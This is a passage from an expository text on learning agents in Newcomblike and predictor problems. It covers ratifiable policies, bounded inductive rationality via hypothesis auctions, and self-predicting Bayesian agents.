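The environment may also react to how likely the agent is to take each action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Driving cautiously on a given day may reduce accidents, but if the car always drives cautiously, other drivers learn this and cut in front of it.

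Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box behind. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. The expected payoffs are

one box: 10p
both boxes: 10p + 5.

As in Agent Simulates Predictor, taking both boxes gives a higher reward for any fixed p, but an agent that always does so earns 5, while one that always takes one box earns 10.

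Bell and colleagues study agents that learn an expected payoff for each action and increasingly choose the action that looks best. They prove that if such an agent explores enough to learn the right payoffs and its policy converges, the limit is *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the policy might take has the highest expected payoff given that the agent uses this policy. The only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes every time, so the agent cannot converge to the policy that earns the most.

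Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs change continuously with the policy, but an agent may not be able to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. Death knows the agent's probabilities and picks a city with the same probabilities. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy. An agent that usually takes the action that seems best but occasionally explores will favour one city or the other at any given time, so its policy never converges.

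A *softmax* agent, which chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated payoff, can sometimes learn to mix. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo has a payoff of 5, so the ratifiable policy is to go there two thirds of the time. The agent reliably converged if it shifted slowly enough from near-random choices to always taking the action with the highest estimated payoff.

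But softmax agents do not always converge. In the Repellor Problem, which has three actions, the only ratifiable policy mixes all three equally. When the agent's policy is close to this mixture, the payoffs favour whichever action the agent already takes more often, which pushes the policy away from the mixture. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges.

The share of rounds in which the agent takes each action may still converge. If the agent nearly always takes the apparently best action, then all actions with a positive long-run share must be equally good when taken every time. In Death in Damascus, an agent that always goes to the same city earns 0, whichever city it is. An agent that alternates between long periods of favouring Damascus and long periods of favouring Aleppo could therefore visit each city in half of the rounds in the long run, as a coin-tossing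 agent does, but earn almost nothing instead of 5.

Even these shares may never settle when the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same probabilities and gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In simulations, an agent that explored 1% of the time favoured each action in turn for longer and longer periods, much like the blocks of doubling length. Bell and colleagues conjecture that its action frequencies never converge, but they have not proved it.

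### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues study an agent that, in each round, chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate of its reward between 0 and 1, and then receives the reward. Only the reward of the chosen option needs to be defined, so they don't have to ask what the agent would have earned by taking a different action.

The agent considers a list of hypotheses about how to act. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Let e_t be the agent's estimate, r_t its reward and h_t the promise of hypothesis h. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

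- *No overestimation.* The average of e_t − r_t has an upper limit of at most zero.
- *Coverage.* If h_t is greater than e_t infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against h. It tests h in some rounds by taking the recommended option, and the total of r_t − h_t over these tests must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which h_t exceeds e_t.

Neither requirement is enough alone. An agent that always estimated 0 would avoid overestimation even if it chose badly. If it always estimated 1 instead, it would never have to test a hypothesis, because no promise could exceed its estimate. To meet both requirements, it must receive the rewards it estimates and test any hypothesis that promises more.

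In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 1/2" is always correct. The agent can therefore estimate less than 1/2 only finitely often, and since it must not overestimate, its average reward must be at least 1/2. The second option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the first in nearly every round. The same proof, with L_t in place of 1/2, gives the general guarantee for an option whose reward is at least L_t.

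The estimates also protect against unfair tests. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses between 0.1 and 0.4 and sometimes between 0.6 and 0.9, and receives the number it picks. One policy takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above 1/2, or the larger one if neither is above 1/2. If the agent tests the first policy only on the low pair and the second only on the high pair, they average 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. But if the first policy's estimate is always the larger number, the estimate is correct in every test, and the agent cannot keep rejecting the policy.

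### Testing hypotheses by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of wealth.

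Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that even one with a bad record eventually has enough points for another test. For example, hypothesis i might get 1/(n i²) points in round n. Its total allowance grows without limit, but all the hypotheses together receive only about 24 points in the first million rounds. The agent's total overestimation in those rounds cannot exceed that amount.

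Such a small allowance makes learning slow. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always delivers 0.5, and the tenth always delivers the 0.9 it promises. The tenth cannot win an auction until its wealth exceeds 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n i²), it wins after about 660 rounds, but the bound on overestimation over a million rounds rises to about 3,300 points.

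If the hypotheses are all those computable within a certain time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that limit. The limit itself is not enough unless the agent almost always estimates 1 or has only one option. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, because it would never take the recommended option.

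### Betting on digits of pi

In round t, the agent chooses between a sure reward x_t and a bet whose reward is the binary digit of pi at position 2^t. If these digits look like fair coin flips to anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent should take the bet when x_t is below 1/2 and the sure reward when x_t is above 1/2. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would calculate each digit instead.

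Following the hypothesis "take x_t and expect x_t" always yields the reward it predicts, so from some round on the agent's estimate is at least x_t. This requirement alone does not make the agent bet, since the agent could meet it by always taking the sure reward.

We can also add the hypothesis "bet on the digit and expect 0.49". The digits average 1/2 in the rounds where the agent tests it, so the reward exceeds the promised 0.49 by an average of 0.01 per test. The agent can therefore estimate less than 0.49 only finitely often. The same argument works for any other promise below 1/2. In the long run, the agent's estimate is at least the larger of x_t and 1/2, up to a vanishing error, and the agent must earn that much on average. If x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the agent must average at least 0.55. It can do this only by betting in nearly all the rounds with 0.3 and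 taking the sure reward in nearly all the rounds with 0.6.

The proof requires the digits to average 1/2 over the rounds in which the agent tests the hypothesis, so the agent must be unable to select rounds with unusually many 0s.

### Games between two such agents

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that two of these agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, and agents that minimise ordinary regret end up defecting.

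Instead, both agents could estimate 0.5, cooperate in 98% of the rounds, and use the rest to test hypotheses that promise more than 0.5. Whenever one agent runs a test, the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting then earns only 0.2, so its record gets worse with every test. Each agent earns at least 0.588 on average and does not overestimate, so both meet the two requirements.

More generally, two such agents can come arbitrarily close to any combination of outcomes in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. Such an agent also gets at least that guaranteed amount in the long run if its hypotheses include the simple constant ones.

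The first result shows what is possible but does not predict what two independently designed agents will do, because the agents in the proof coordinate their tests with the other player's punishments. They reject the hypothesis "cooperate and expect 0.6", which would be accurate in 98% of the rounds, because they test it only when the other player defects. The coverage requirement allows this because it lets the agent choose which rounds count as tests.

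### What the theory leaves out

The theory covers only rewards in the current round, so its agents do badly with the two buttons. Left always gives 0.25 plus any bonus from the previous round. If the agent presses Right in a share r of the rounds, the guarantee requires it to earn at least 0.25 + 0.5r on average, but it earns only about 0.25 + 0.25r. Both can hold only if r tends to zero. The agent therefore learns to press Left almost all the time, like an agent that minimises ordinary regret. It would learn to press Right if each decision covered a batch of 47 presses of the same button.

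An agent can also fall into traps. If a hypothesis recommends a disastrous act and predicts a reward of 1, an agent with lower estimates must eventually test the hypothesis. If the act reduces all later rewards to zero, the agent can still satisfy both requirements by lowering its estimates.

But the theory and regret minimisation disagree about some problems that involve a predictor. In another version of Newcomb's problem by Oesterheld and colleagues, the reward for action 1 is 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes action 1, and the reward for action 2 is p/4 higher. Always taking action 1 earns 0.75 per round with a regret of 0.25, while always taking action 2 earns 0.25 with no regret. Such cases are one reason they reject low regret as a requirement. In the standard Newcomb's problem, their agents learn to take one box because that option reliably gives a high reward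 when they take it.

The questions they leave open include whether the frequencies of the agents' actions in games converge to standard equilibria, and whether stronger requirements could make the estimates as consistent with one another as a logical inductor's prices.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) returns to Bayesian mixtures, but its agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each hypothesis in the mixture describes a whole universe that contains the agent, so the agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

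A Solomonoff-style prior encourages this kind of reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The predictions converge to the truth even if the other agents keep changing, as long as the actual universe, including the agent itself, is one of the hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet this condition for a class that includes all computable universes.

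They prove that, under this condition, the agents' behaviour approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. These beliefs need not match the real similarities between the agents, although an objective version of the equilibrium requires them to. Bounded inductive rationality does not require a true hypothesis on the list and has a computable construction, but its guarantees cover only rewards in the current round.
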